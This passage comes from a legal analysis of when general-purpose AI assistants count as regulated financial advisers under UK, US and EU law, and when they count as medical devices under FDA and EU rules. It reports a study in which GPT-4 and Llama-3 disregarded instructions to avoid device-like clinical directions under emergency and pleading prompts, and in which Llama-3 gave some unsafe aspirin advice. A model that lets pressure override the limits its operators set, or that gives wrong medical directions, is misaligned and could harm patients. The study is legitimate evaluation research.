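Statutes on financial advice apply to an activity, so it matters little who wrote a chatbot's answer or whether a second user could see it, since human advisers have always worked in private with one client at a time. Request (d), in which the imaginary assistant names a fund for the user to buy, looks close to what a financial adviser does. Yet the FCA maintains that people who use general-purpose assistants are not receiving regulated advice, a position that has less support in the wording of the law than one might expect.

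### The British test

Section 19 of the Financial Services and Markets Act 2000 forbids anyone to carry on a regulated activity in the UK without authorisation or an exemption. Breaking this "general prohibition" is a crime that carries up to two years in prison, although a defendant who took all reasonable precautions has a defence. The Regulated Activities Order, which the Treasury can amend, lists the regulated activities. Article 53 of the order covers "advising on investments", which applies if the advice concerns the merits of buying, selling or holding a particular investment and the person receives it as an investor or potential investor.

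A "particular" investment means something like shares in a named company or units in a named fund. The view that shares beat bonds over twenty years is generic advice, which needs no authorisation. "Buy a cheap global index fund" is probably still generic, because dozens of products fit the description. The answer becomes advice on a particular investment when the assistant names a fund, which many users will ask it to do next.

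The FCA's guidance treats facts and figures as information, whereas advice on "merits" involves an opinion and is in effect a recommendation. The distinction can become unclear when somebody selects the facts. A list of ten funds with their charges is information, but a list that gives only the good points of one fund may amount to a recommendation. Chatbots make the distinction harder to draw because they often go on to say which option makes sense for most people.

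The person asking must be an investor, so the rules don't cover answers to a student who asks about a fund for coursework. This requirement will rarely help the company avoid regulation, because someone who asks what to buy is clearly asking as an investor.

None of these elements depends on the company's intent or marketing. A shampoo's classification can depend on its maker's claims, but Article 53 has no such test, so the imaginary company's promise of help with everyday questions does not exclude request (d).

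The company's better argument is that it does not advise "by way of business". *The Mills Review* (Mills, 2026), a study of AI in retail finance that the FCA's board commissioned, explains this as acting continuously and for commercial purposes. The test is narrower for investment advice, because a Treasury order requires that the person carry on the business of engaging in such activities. Under the FCA's guidance, the relevant factors are how continuous the activity is, whether it has a commercial element, and how large it is, both in itself and relative to the person's other activities.

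These factors conflict for a general-purpose assistant. Questions about investments may be a tiny share of its conversations, but that can still mean millions of answers a year, many of them to paying subscribers. If proportion is decisive, a start-up whose chatbot advises two thousand people about funds and does little else needs authorisation, while a company whose general-purpose assistant gives such advice to two million people does not.

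Two exclusions might also help the company. Article 54 exempts written advice in newspapers and in regularly updated news or information services, if their main purpose is neither to give investment advice nor to get people to deal in investments. A general-purpose assistant easily meets the purpose condition, but a judge might doubt that a private conversation is a news or information service. Article 72 lets some overseas companies advise people in the UK who approached them without having been unlawfully solicited. This exclusion could cover an American developer, but not one that carries on regulated activities from a permanent British office.

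### Guidance and personal recommendations

"Guidance" is the industry's word for help that stops short of regulated advice. A firm gives guidance when it explains how pensions work or narrows a customer's options without telling them which to choose.

A firm makes a personal recommendation when it recommends a transaction in a particular investment to someone and either presents it as suitable for them or bases it on their circumstances. A recommendation issued exclusively to the public does not count.

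Since 2018, most authorised firms have come under Article 53 only when they make a personal recommendation. Companies without authorisation are still subject to the wider definition, which covers any advice on the merits of an investment. If a user asks whether a named fund is a good investment and a chatbot that knows nothing about the user says yes, this is not regulated advice when the chatbot belongs to a bank, but it may be when the chatbot belongs to an unauthorised company.

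Banks tend to complain of the opposite. Regulated firms told Mills that they cannot offer the kind of personalised support that unregulated AI platforms provide. Both descriptions can be accurate because the definition of advice is stricter for unregulated firms, but it has no effect on those that the business test, or the FCA's reading of it, places outside regulation.

### Targeted support

Only about 9% of UK adults receive traditional regulated advice in a year. Full advice is often expensive because the adviser has to establish the client's circumstances and show that the recommendation suits them. Guidance is cheaper but leaves the choice to the customer. A new regulated activity called targeted support, which falls between advice and guidance, took effect in April 2026.

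A firm that provides targeted support defines a group of customers with common characteristics and offers people who fit a suggestion designed for that group. For example, it might identify customers in their fifties who hold far more cash than they need for emergencies, and suggest a fund designed for them. The suggestion can go beyond guidance, but the firm does not have to assess each person's whole situation. Targeted support covers pensions and investments, and only authorised firms with the right permission may provide it.

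A developer could apply for that permission, but a general-purpose assistant would not fit it well. Targeted support requires the firm to prepare suggestions for groups in advance, while a language model writes a new answer from what the user has told it. Mills expects AI to produce recommendations far more personal than this regime allows, and suggests that the FCA might later let firms use AI on a more individual basis if the risk of error falls.

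### Newsletters and the American exclusion for publishers

In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 defines an adviser as anyone who, for compensation, is in the business of advising others about the value of securities or whether to buy or sell them. The definition includes advice given "through publications or writings". It also covers people who regularly issue reports on securities for compensation. An adviser must register with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) or a state unless an exemption applies, and owes clients a fiduciary duty, meaning it must act in their best interests.

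The business requirement is easier to satisfy in the United States than in Britain. Under a 1987 SEC staff interpretation, a person is in the business of advising if they give advice about specific securities more than on rare, isolated occasions, even if their main work is something else. The staff also read "compensation" to mean any economic benefit. A company that charges a monthly fee for an assistant that often recommends funds would seem to meet both requirements.

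Its main defence would be the exclusion for the publisher of a genuine newspaper, news magazine or financial publication "of general and regular circulation". The Supreme Court interpreted those words in *Lowe v. SEC* in 1985. The SEC had revoked the registration of Christopher Lowe's advisory firm after he was convicted of offences that included misappropriating a client's money. Lowe kept selling newsletters that told subscribers which stocks to buy and sell, and the SEC sued to stop him.

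All eight justices who took part ruled for Lowe. Five held that the exclusion covered his newsletters. The newsletters counted as genuine because they offered disinterested commentary rather than stock promotion, and as having regular circulation because Lowe did not time them to particular market events. Most importantly, everyone received the same recommendations. The majority held that Lowe did not need to register while his communications with subscribers remained "entirely impersonal". The other three justices thought that barring him from publishing would violate the First Amendment.

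It is unclear whether an answer written for one user can be a "publication". The company could argue that it offers the same model to everyone, has no relationship of trust with the user and never manages anyone's money. It could add that requiring a licence for software that discusses stocks would restrict speech, the same concern that the three concurring justices had.

These arguments work fairly well when the assistant gives everyone much the same view of a fund, as a newsletter would. They are weak once it uses someone's age, savings and plans to choose an investment. Nobody else receives that answer, so it has no general circulation, and the majority in *Lowe* contrasted Lowe's newsletters with advice fitted to a client's circumstances. The arguments would also be awkward for the company if it had claimed in a Section 230 case that it was not the publisher of what its chatbot wrote.

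The SEC's earlier statements on AI do not settle whether a chatbot's maker is an adviser. In January 2024, the SEC and two other regulatory bodies issued an alert telling investors not to rely solely on AI-generated information. Two months later, the SEC settled cases against two advisory firms, Delphia and Global Predictions, for a combined $400,000, but those cases concerned allegedly false claims about the firms' use of AI. The SEC does treat automated investment services, or "robo-advisers", as advisers, which suggests that a company can be responsible for advice its software gives.

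### The European definition

The EU regulates investment advice under its MiFID II directive, which defines it as personal recommendations to a client about transactions in financial instruments, whether the client asks for them or the firm volunteers them. The British definition of a personal recommendation is nearly identical because it comes from the same body of law.

The detailed EU rules used to exclude from investment advice any recommendation made only "through distribution channels or to the public". A 2017 regulation dropped the reference to distribution channels, and its recitals explain that advice sent over the internet can be personal. Anyone relying on the remaining exclusion, for recommendations made only to the public, therefore has to show that the recommendation itself was addressed to everyone, because a visitor can still receive investment advice from a website that is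 open to all of Europe.

The European Securities and Markets Authority (ESMA), which coordinates national regulators, warned consumers in March 2025 about using AI to invest, saying that AI tools can be inaccurate and that no financial regulator authorises or supervises the public ones. The warning describes users' current protection but does not settle whether a company whose assistant makes personal recommendations should have been authorised.

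### Request (d) in three versions

An answer to the question "What is an index fund?" falls outside all three regimes. The assistant can explain that such a fund tracks a list of shares and usually charges less than one whose manager picks them, without naming a particular investment or offering an opinion on whether to buy one.

The answer to "Which funds are cheapest?" is less clear. It names particular investments, but a list ordered by annual charge is factual. In Britain, it becomes advice on merits if the assistant adds that the first fund is the best choice. If the company is not authorised, it does not matter that the assistant knew nothing about the user. In the EU, this remark is not investment advice, because the assistant has neither considered the user's circumstances nor presented the fund as suitable for the user. In the United States, the remark could count as advice about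 securities, but the company could reasonably argue under *Lowe* that it was impersonal.

In the last version, the user writes, "I am 58 with £40,000; what should I buy?" If the assistant says that people near retirement often hold a mix of shares and bonds, the answer is still generic. If it names a fund and says it suits someone about nine years from retirement, it has made a personal recommendation. That recommendation meets the British and European definitions, and the reasoning in *Lowe* does not cover it. In Britain, the company would have to rely on the business test or an exclusion.

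Before answering that question, a competent human adviser would ask about debts, income, other pensions and how much the client could afford to lose. The FCA's suitability rules require an authorised adviser to find this out. An assistant that answers without asking may still have given regulated advice, and given it badly, because a personal recommendation needs only some consideration of the person's circumstances.

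### What a disclaimer changes

Many assistants add that their answers are not financial advice, which can matter in borderline cases. If the assistant lists several funds and makes clear that it is not suggesting any of them, the disclaimer supports treating the list as information rather than advice. It may also show that the assistant did not present a fund as suitable for the user, and it can make it harder for the user to claim later that they were misled about what the service was.

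A recommendation can also be personal because the assistant based it on the user's circumstances, and a disclaimer does not change that. "This is not advice, but at 58 you should put the £40,000 in this fund" is still a recommendation to buy. In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act voids any term that binds a client to waive compliance with the Act.

In October 2026 Jessica Rusu, the FCA's chief data, information and intelligence officer, asked the makers of general-purpose AI tools for "clear, proportionate and consistent disclaimers", according to EconoTimes' *UK Regulator Urges AI Providers to Clarify Financial Advice Limits* (2026). The FCA set no deadline. The request follows from its view that these tools are outside its remit, which would make the main danger that users believe they have protections they lack. A disclaimer does not solve the problem if the tools are giving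 regulated advice.

### How many people ask, and how good the answers are

Estimates of how many people use AI for their finances differ widely. ITPro's *FCA recommends expanded powers to boost financial services AI regulation* cites the 2025 Consumer Digital Index, in which 56% of UK adults, or about 28 million people, said they had used AI for financial advice in the previous year. In the survey for Mills, which had a nationally representative sample of 5,026 adults, 67% used AI for any purpose. But only 16% of those who had carried out a financial task used it for financial services, mainly to get information or suggestions.

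The gap probably reflects the wording of the questions more than a change in behaviour. In everyday speech, "financial advice" can include help with a household budget, while the narrower question brings to mind pensions and loans. Neither figure shows how many people have asked which investment to buy. In the Mills survey, 24% of those who used AI for financial services had uploaded personal financial data, which suggests that the third version of request (d) is realistic.

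Use appears to be much higher among young people interested in investing. FStech's *Young investors trust AI despite gaps in regulatory understanding, warns FCA* describes an FCA survey of 666 adults aged 18 to 40 who held investments or were thinking of buying some within a year. About 80% of the less experienced investors had used AI for help with investing, EconoTimes reports, and 44% of the younger respondents wrongly believed that AI-generated financial information was regulated. The sample left out older people and anyone with no plans to invest, so these results do not describe the public as a whole. In the larger Mills survey, only 40% knew they would have no formal recourse if they followed a general-purpose tool's advice on investment options.

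There is less evidence on the quality of the answers, and it goes out of date quickly. In 2025 the consumer group Which? put 40 questions about money, law, health, travel and consumer rights to six AI tools and had experts score the answers. Overall scores ranged from 55% for Meta AI to 71% for Perplexity. In one question, Which? asked how to invest a £25,000 annual ISA allowance, when the limit for these tax-free savings accounts was £20,000. ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot did not point out the mistake, so a user who followed their answers could have broken the rules.

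*Using GPT-4 for Financial Advice* (Fieberg, Hornuf and Streich, 2023), an earlier study, was more favourable. It examined portfolios that GPT-4 suggested for hypothetical investors with different attitudes to risk and abilities to bear losses. The portfolios reflected those differences, and their past risk-adjusted returns were about as good as those of a professionally managed benchmark. However, they leaned too heavily towards the investor's home market and hardly changed with the investor's time horizon. Past returns are also an easy test for a model that may have learned from its training data which investments did well.

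Both studies tested models since replaced by much stronger ones, so current assistants probably do better. But researchers wrote the questions in both studies, whereas people with money problems may leave out the fact that matters most. Even a stronger model cannot account for an omitted debt unless it prompts the user for that information. Debt advice bodies told Mills about clients who had arrived with incorrect information from general-purpose tools. Advisers then had to guide these clients back to a safer course. These individual reports do not show how often this happens.

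### The FCA's position

The FCA included general-purpose language models in its perimeter report for the first time in March 2026. It wrote that people who use them are not receiving regulated advice, and have no access to the Financial Ombudsman Service or the compensation scheme for customers of failed firms. Its reason was that tools such as ChatGPT and Claude "aren't set up to help consumers with financial advice". But a language model that a company deploys specifically to give financial advice is likely to be inside the perimeter.

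The distinction between tools built to give advice and general-purpose assistants is easy to apply and gives specialist firms a reasonably clear answer. It has less basis in Article 53, which concerns what the adviser communicates, not what the tool is for. Perhaps the FCA has the business test in mind, since a company that builds an advice tool is plainly in the business of advising. If so, its conclusion depends on how people use an assistant and how its maker earns money, and both can change. Fatchett argues in *Is the FCA ignoring an obvious breach of the regulatory perimeter?* that the FCA's conclusion "deserves serious scrutiny", and tested it by asking several widely available models for financial advice.

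In its perimeter report, the FCA separated issues that need a change in the law from other issues outside its perimeter. It put general-purpose models in the second group and said it would focus on making sure consumers understand what it regulates.

Parliament has pressed regulators to do more about AI. In January 2026, the House of Commons Treasury Committee concluded that they were not doing enough and gave the FCA and the Treasury end-of-year deadlines, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Its demands mostly concerned AI inside regulated firms and the oversight of critical suppliers, so meeting them would not decide ChatGPT's regulatory status. In September, Hughes (2026) reported in *FCA pressed by Lords over regulating ChatGPT* that members of the House of Lords had challenged the FCA directly on that point.

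Sheldon Mills, who led the FCA's review, concluded in his report of 6 July 2026 that the regulatory framework was sound but that AI would strain some parts of it sooner than others. The report describes five roles for the human user, from an operator who treats AI as a tool to an observer who watches it act within agreed limits. The middle role is the consultant, who gets a recommendation from the AI and makes the decision. Mills expects the perimeter to come under pressure at this stage, because personalised recommendations resemble regulated activity even when they come from outside the perimeter. Request (d) is already at this stage. If the assistant also placed the order, its maker would have to consider whether it was arranging deals, a separate regulated activity.

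His first recommendation was that the FCA consider reviewing general-purpose models outside the perimeter within three to six months. The review would examine how people use the models, what harm might result, and how the business test and the boundary between advice and guidance apply to conversations. The FCA would then decide whether to amend its guidance, recommend a change in the law or leave things as they are.

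The six months end on 6 January 2027. EconoTimes reported that by October 2026 the FCA was taking six of the seven recommendations into its current work. But Sara Woodroffe, the FCA's head of consumer investments, said that month that the regulator would not advocate legislative change on AI, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA stands firm on not advocating for legislative change on AI* (2026). That seems to rule out one of the three outcomes for now.

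### Whether to extend the perimeter

Supporters of an extension can point out that the user in request (d) needs the same protection whether the recommendation comes from a bank's app or a general-purpose assistant. If the bank's advice is unsuitable, the user can complain to the ombudsman, who can order compensation, but if the assistant's is, the user may have only a claim under general consumer law. Mills notes that this law may sometimes provide redress, but cites a Law Commission paper that found its effectiveness can depend on context.

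There is also an argument from competition, because regulated firms pay for compliance and restrict what their chatbots may say, while a rival without those costs can answer customers directly. Mills warns that referral fees, paid placement and preferential routing could turn general-purpose assistants into sales channels before regulators respond. The company would then have a reason, hidden from the user, to recommend one fund over another. Existing law might already apply, because an unauthorised company generally cannot promote an investment unless an authorised firm approves the promotion.

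One argument against requiring authorisation for request (d) is that some people would get no advice at all. Many developers would probably train their assistants to refuse the request, and cautious ones might also refuse the question about the cheapest funds. A wealthy user could go to an adviser, but others would be left with search results, social media or friends. Mills estimates that people in the UK hold £300 billion in low-interest accounts, so people can also lose out when an assistant refuses, although this harm won't appear in complaints to an ombudsman.

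The scope of an extension is also unclear. A rule for every assistant that can discuss investments would cover nearly all of them, while a rule for assistants that companies market as advisers would add little to current law. Mills found no sign that technology firms wanted to make financial services a core business, which weakens the case for treating them as financial firms. A narrower rule could apply only when an assistant recommends a named product based on the user's circumstances, or when its maker is paid for the recommendation.

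The argument for equal protection is strong for named products but weak for general explanations, which anyone can give without authorisation. Article 53 makes it doubtful that personal recommendations from general-purpose assistants are outside the perimeter now, although people debating whether to extend it tend to assume they are. Mills thinks guidance could provide early clarity without new legislation. But if the FCA published a wider reading of the business test, companies that had relied on its present view could find that their assistants were already breaching the general prohibition.

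## When a chatbot counts as a medical device

Medical device law starts with the purpose a maker intends for its software, whereas British financial law looks at what an adviser communicates, whatever purpose the maker claims. A program that estimates someone's risk of a heart attack is a medical device if its maker intends people to use it for diagnosis or treatment, but may not be one if the maker intends something else. Companies that offer general-purpose assistants usually state that these are not for medical use, but people still ask the assistants about symptoms. The main dispute is whether such a disclaimer keeps an assistant outside the law. The disclaimer carries more weight in Europe than in the United States.

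### How the FDA can show intent

Section 201(h) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act defines a device as an instrument, machine or similar article intended to diagnose a disease or other condition, or to cure, relieve, treat or prevent a disease. An article can also be a device if its maker intends it to affect the structure or function of the body. The FDA relied on this wording when it tried to regulate cigarettes. Device makers may have to register with the agency, meet quality standards, report injuries and obtain clearance or approval before selling a device.

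The FDA regulation *Meaning of intended uses* (eCFR, 2021) defines intended use as the "objective intent" of whoever is legally responsible for the product's labelling. The FDA infers this intent from outward evidence and does not have to prove what anyone privately thought. The evidence can include labels, advertisements, spoken statements, the product's design and the circumstances in which the company distributes it. It can also include the company's knowledge that people use the product for a purpose that is not in its labelling or advertising.

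That last kind of evidence seems to be a legal risk for AI companies, because they know that people ask their chatbots medical questions. The regulation says the FDA will not conclude that a company intends a new use for an authorised device solely because the company knows that health professionals use it that way. But this limit covers only devices that are already authorised or exempt from authorisation, so it doesn't protect an unauthorised chatbot that patients consult at home. The company's better argument is that the regulation says only that known use "may" show intent, so neither the FDA nor a court has to find that a company intends everything its customers do with its product.

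A product's design can suggest that it is a medical device or that it isn't. Sidley's *Five Ways FDA's New Final Rule on Intended Use Could Affect Consumer* (2021) quotes the FDA as saying that it may consider a product's characteristics when deciding whether the product is a device. An app with a body outline on which users mark their moles is plainly for checking moles. An upload button that a general assistant uses for photographs of menus, circuit boards and moles is much weaker evidence of a medical purpose.

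### The exclusions of 2016

In December 2016, Congress removed five kinds of software function from the definition of a device through the 21st Century Cures Act. One exclusion covers software "for maintaining or encouraging a healthy lifestyle" if it is unrelated to diagnosing, treating or preventing a disease. This includes a program that plays soothing music to help people manage stress, but not one that claims to treat an anxiety disorder.

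Another exclusion covers clinical decision support, meaning software that helps someone make medical decisions. FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out four conditions, all of which the software must meet:

- its maker does not intend it to acquire, process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a laboratory test, or a pattern or signal from a system such as a heart monitor;
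- it displays, analyses or prints medical information about a patient or other medical information, such as clinical guidelines;
- it supports or gives recommendations to a health care professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition;
- it enables that professional to review the basis for the recommendations independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Support aimed at patients fails the third condition, because a patient is not a health care professional. It also fits poorly with the reasoning behind the fourth, since Congress left some software unregulated because a trained person would check its advice, and most patients cannot do that. So software could give a doctor three possible diagnoses with references and not be a device, but software that gave the same answer to the doctor's patient would not be excluded. The National Law Review noted that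 an earlier draft of the guidance had covered tools for patients and caregivers, but the final 2022 version left them out.

The FDA states that software functions which give recommendations to patients or caregivers "meet the definition of a device". Read literally, this goes further than the statute. Software that doesn't qualify for an exclusion from the definition is a device only if its maker intends a medical use. The FDA's statement makes sense for software offered as decision support, such as a calculator that tells people with diabetes how much insulin to take. It does not settle whether an assistant is a device when its maker disclaims any medical purpose.

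Congress also let the government bring an excluded software function back under the device rules, after notice and a comment period, if it finds that the function would be reasonably likely to have serious adverse health consequences.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

On 6 January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on both exclusions without asking for public comment. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*, by the lawyers Gonzalez and Newberger (2026), called this unusual for such significant changes. Critics of the 2022 decision-support guidance included the chairman of the Senate's health committee. They argued that the FDA had imposed conditions with no basis in the statute, according to Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026).

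The main change concerns software that gives a doctor one answer instead of a list. The FDA still thinks that a specific diagnosis or treatment instruction fails the third condition, because it directs the doctor's judgement. But when only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other condition, the FDA now uses enforcement discretion, a stated choice not to enforce the rules. A program can therefore recommend a single antibiotic to a doctor based on the patient's symptoms and history. If it also analyses laboratory signals to diagnose the infection, the FDA will treat it as a regulated device.

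The revision also moved urgency from the third condition to the fourth. The FDA is concerned that a doctor in an emergency has no time to check the software's reasoning and is more likely to follow it blindly. The agency reissued the document on 29 January to remove a reference to urgency that the first revision had left under the third condition.

Neither document mentions large language models. The only mention of AI is in the decision-support guidance, which lists "AI/ML techniques" among the methods that a developer might need to describe to doctors. Apart from that, Gonzalez and Newberger are right that neither document specifically mentions AI, even though the FDA's commissioner presented the revisions as a way to promote AI innovation.

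At an online meeting for industry in March, Aneesh Deoras, an official in the FDA's digital health centre, was asked how the fourth condition applies to language models. He replied that software built on one may meet the condition if it sufficiently enables a professional to review the basis for its recommendations (FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software, Final Guidance* (2026)), and referred developers to the guidance.

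Those details are hard to provide for a general-purpose model. The guidance recommends that developers describe the data behind the software and the clinical studies that validated it, and explain how its logic applied to the particular patient. A model trained on vast and varied text has no short list of sources, and the explanation it writes may not reflect how it produced the answer. A product that retrieves published guidelines, quotes them and shows how the patient's details match them has a much better chance of meeting these recommendations, because the doctor can check the answer against the guideline even if the model's internal workings remain obscure.

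### The dispute over WHOOP's blood pressure feature

The changes to the wellness guidance mostly concern wearable sensors and followed the FDA's public dispute with WHOOP, which makes a screenless fitness band. WHOOP's Blood Pressure Insights feature gave users a daily estimate of their blood pressure. The company told the FDA that the feature was for wellness, not diagnosis, so the 2016 exclusion applied. The agency met with WHOOP twice in May 2025, was not persuaded, and sent a warning letter on 14 July.

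In that letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2025), the FDA argued that a blood pressure estimate is "inherently associated" with diagnosing high or low blood pressure, whatever the company says about it. It pointed to the feature's coloured gauge, which showed a target range, and to the website's promise of "medical-grade" insights. The FDA said disclaimers could not outweigh the design of a feature whose whole function was to estimate blood pressure, and it had evidence that some people were using the feature to monitor hypertension. It also rejected the idea that the feature was low risk. A falsely low reading could reassure someone who needed treatment, and high blood pressure often has no symptoms that would make them doubt it.

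*Blood Pressure Rising* (Gonzalez, Petrikovsky and Newberger, 2025) called the FDA's approach aggressive and noted that, less than a month earlier, Health Secretary Robert F. Kennedy Jr. had told Congress that he would like all Americans to use wearables. In August, Bloomberg Law's *Whoop Refuses to Pull Blood Pressure Tool After FDA Warning* (2025) reported that WHOOP had refused to switch off its blood pressure feature.

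The FDA then revised its guidance. Under *General Wellness* (2026), a product can estimate blood pressure with a non-invasive sensor and still count as a wellness product if it meets several conditions. Its maker must intend the numbers solely for wellness, and must have validated them if they resemble the values doctors use. The product must not prompt specific medical action or claim to be medical grade. One of the guidance's examples is a wrist-worn device that reports sleep, pulse and blood pressure, which seems to resemble WHOOP's. The law firm Blank Rome's *FDA Loosens the Reins on Wearable Tech* described the revision as a step back from the warning letter.

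The FDA closed the case on 17 June 2026. Its letter, *WHOOP, Inc. MARCS-CMS 709755* (2026), says that the agency does not intend to enforce the device rules against the feature "as modified", and cites both WHOOP's changes and the new guidance. The letter does not list the changes, though WHOOP presumably had to drop the "medical-grade" claim. It also does not concede that the feature was never a device. Since the warning letter, the FDA had changed its view of which products deserved its attention, but Congress had not changed the definition of a device, and high blood pressure was no less dangerous.

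WHOOP's case can support either side of the argument about chatbots. An opinion that a mole looks malignant is at least as closely connected to diagnosis as a blood pressure reading, so under the reasoning of the 2025 letter, a disclaimer would not be enough to avoid regulation. But WHOOP's feature did only one thing, and the FDA could infer its purpose from that. A general-purpose assistant gives an opinion on a mole because a user asked for one, using abilities that its maker may have developed for other reasons.

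### Intended purpose in the EU and Britain

Whether the EU's Medical Device Regulation of 2017 covers a product also depends on what the manufacturer intends, but the range of evidence for that intent is narrower. A product's "intended purpose" is the use described in its label, instructions, promotional material and sales statements, and in the manufacturer's own clinical evaluation. The definition does not mention design or known use as separate evidence. The recitals add that software for lifestyle and well-being is not a medical device, and that general-purpose software does not become one merely because somebody uses it in a health care setting.

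The Court of Justice of the European Union had already made the manufacturer's purpose decisive under the older directive. In *Brain Products* (2012), it held that equipment for recording electrical activity in the brain was not a medical device if its maker did not intend a medical use. In *Snitem* (2017), a French trade association and Philips challenged national certification rules for software that helps doctors to prescribe. The court held that software with a function that uses a particular patient's data to detect contraindications, drug interactions and excessive doses is a device, at least with respect to that function, even if the software does not act on the body.

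Together these cases give a chatbot company a fairly clear way to keep its product from counting as a medical device. Most assistants will check one patient's drugs against each other when asked, which is the sort of thing devices do. But the company can argue that, unlike the manufacturer in *Snitem*, it did not make its product for that purpose. European regulators' joint guidance on software, revised in 2025, follows similar lines. Software is a device only if it does more with data than store it or run a simple search, does so for the benefit of individual patients, and its maker intends a medical purpose.

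Once software counts as a device, Rule 11 of the Regulation determines its risk class. Software that provides information for decisions about diagnosis or treatment is in class IIa or higher. Class IIa is the second lowest, and an independent body must assess the manufacturer's evidence. The class rises to IIb if a wrong decision could cause a serious deterioration in someone's health, and to III, the highest, if such a decision could cause death or irreversible harm.

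Great Britain left the EU's system before the Regulation applied, so Rule 11 never took effect there. Under Britain's older rules, much diagnostic software has been in the lowest class. The test for whether software is a device at all is much the same as the EU's. In 2023, Britain's Medicines and Healthcare products Regulatory Agency (MHRA) said that a language model is likely to be a device if its developer adapts it for medical purposes or claims that people can use it for them. A general-purpose model is unlikely to be one if its developer makes no such claims. In its 2025 guidance on digital mental health tools, the MHRA considered what a tool does as well as what its maker intends, so a simple mood diary need not count as a device.

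A disclaimer therefore works better in Europe, but it has to match the company's other claims. If a company claims on its website that its chatbot can identify the cause of a rash, it cannot cancel that claim in its terms of use. *New regulatory thinking is needed for AI-based personalised drug and cell therapies*, a 2024 paper on cancer treatment, says that chatbots already on sale, which claimed to give patients medical advice, were reaching the EU market in a way that was "likely illegal".

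### Answers that look like a device's

Stephen Gilbert, a professor of medical device regulation at TU Dresden, argued in 2023 that chatbots should need approval before they gave medical advice. He told MEDICA, a medical trade fair, that language models often produced convincing statements that were verifiably wrong, and that nobody could be certain of the quality of their clinical information. He made this argument in the first months of ChatGPT, and the models have since improved greatly. The legal difficulty he identified remains, because it comes from the difference between what a company says its product is for and what the product will do.

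Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter (2025), in *Unregulated large language models produce medical device-like output*, measured that difference. They told GPT-4 and Llama-3 to act as doctor's-office decision-support tools that were not authorised as devices, and to avoid specific diagnoses and treatment instructions, especially in emergencies. Each model then received three requests in turn. The first asked for preventive care advice, the second described an emergency, such as a cardiac arrest or an opioid overdose, and the third was a plea from a "desperate intern" who did not know what to do. The researchers ran each of five clinical settings five times, giving 25 answers per model to each request. They repeated the experiment with 48 examples from the FDA's own guidance added to the instructions.

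The table shows how many answers gave the kind of specific direction that the FDA associates with a device.

| Request | GPT-4, short instructions | GPT-4, with 48 examples | Llama-3, short instructions | Llama-3, with 48 examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive care | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Emergency | 100% | 100% | 52% | 52% |
| "Desperate intern" | 80% | 68% | 36% | 76% |

Even without the plea, GPT-4 went against its instructions in every emergency. Llama-3 sometimes began to give device-like advice on preventive care too, then replaced it with a refusal.

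Most of this behaviour is hard to call bad. If someone has stopped breathing after an overdose, an assistant should advise giving naloxone even if doing so makes it count as a medical device. Weissman and colleagues judged all the suggestions clinically appropriate and many suitable for a bystander. That judgement seems generous to Llama-3. Their own selection of its recommendations includes aspirin for anaphylaxis, stroke and opioid overdose, although aspirin treats neither anaphylaxis nor an overdose and can worsen a stroke caused by bleeding.

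The experiment shows that instructions alone did not keep those two models within a legal category. It does not show that either model was a device, because device status depends on intended use and the researchers gave the models a task their makers disclaimed. An earlier version of the study, *Large language model non-compliance with FDA guidance for clinical decision support devices* (Weissman, Mankowitz and Kanter, 2024), described the output as violating the FDA's requirements. The published version more accurately calls it "device-like". The 2026 guidance would probably not change the results for emergencies much, since urgent advice can still fail the fourth condition. The experiment tested advice to clinicians, but it is more common for a patient to ask at home, and the exclusion does not cover advice to patients, however carefully the model words its answer.

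*Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, published in February 2026, reports a randomised trial in which 1,298 members of the public worked through ten medical scenarios, trying to identify the condition and decide what to do. Some had help from GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, and a control group used other sources. The models assessed the scenarios accurately on their own, but people who used them made no better decisions than people who relied on traditional sources such as internet searches, according to JUCM, a journal of urgent care medicine.

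The trial is a good reason not to accept a model's exam scores as proof that it is safe for patients, and device regulation can require evidence about real users. The trial gives less support to the claim that chatbots are especially dangerous, because it compared them with ordinary searching, which the FDA does not try to approve. All three models are also out of date. A newer one may be better at asking about a symptom the user forgot to mention, which would matter more here than additional medical knowledge.

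### The case against treating assistants as devices

Marty Makary, who led the FDA when it revised the guidance, gave a practical reason for leaving general-purpose assistants alone. If something is "simply providing information like ChatGPT or Google", he told Fox News, "we're not going to outrun that lion". Pharmaceutical Executive (2026) reported that the FDA would not shut down a product over one inaccurate result but would guard against major safety concerns. Makary was describing priorities, and he left open whether an answer about the user's own symptoms is still just information. In an interview published by Penn LDI, a health policy institute at the University of Pennsylvania, Weissman distinguished a general question such as "What is pneumonia?" from the question of how to treat a particular person's pneumonia now, and a chatbot can move from the first to the second in two messages.

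A more serious objection is that the device rules may be impossible to apply to a general-purpose model. The FDA normally authorises a device for a specific use, but users can ask an assistant about any disease. Manufacturers in the EU must identify and control a device's risks, and *Walking Backward to Ensure Risk Management of Large Language Models in Medicine* argues that a model's general capabilities conflict with that approach. *Evidence Synthesis of the Ethical and Legal Challenges of Generative Artificial Intelligence* notes that regulators also expect manufacturers to assess and validate changes before making them. AI companies, however, update their models often. The FDA does let makers of AI devices obtain approval in advance for a defined range of updates, but a completely new model would be difficult to fit within that range.

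This resembles the problem with cigarettes in *Brown & Williamson*, where calling a product a device meant applying a whole statute that did not suit it. A company that could not prove its assistant safe for every condition might block health questions. People who could not easily see a professional would lose the most, as with financial advice.

The objection is weaker for products built for health. Their makers can choose which conditions to cover, test the software on those conditions and train it to decline questions about others. Weissman and colleagues suggest better methods for keeping a model within its authorised use, or a new route to authorisation for "generalized" decision support. They acknowledge that nobody yet knows the best way to assess safety and effectiveness across so many uses. *A future role for health applications of large language models*, a review from Gilbert's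 university, also treats variable output and invented answers as obstacles to approval under existing law. These difficulties are reasons to design a better process, but they do not by themselves show that a health chatbot falls outside the current one.

### ChatGPT Health and Amazon's Health AI

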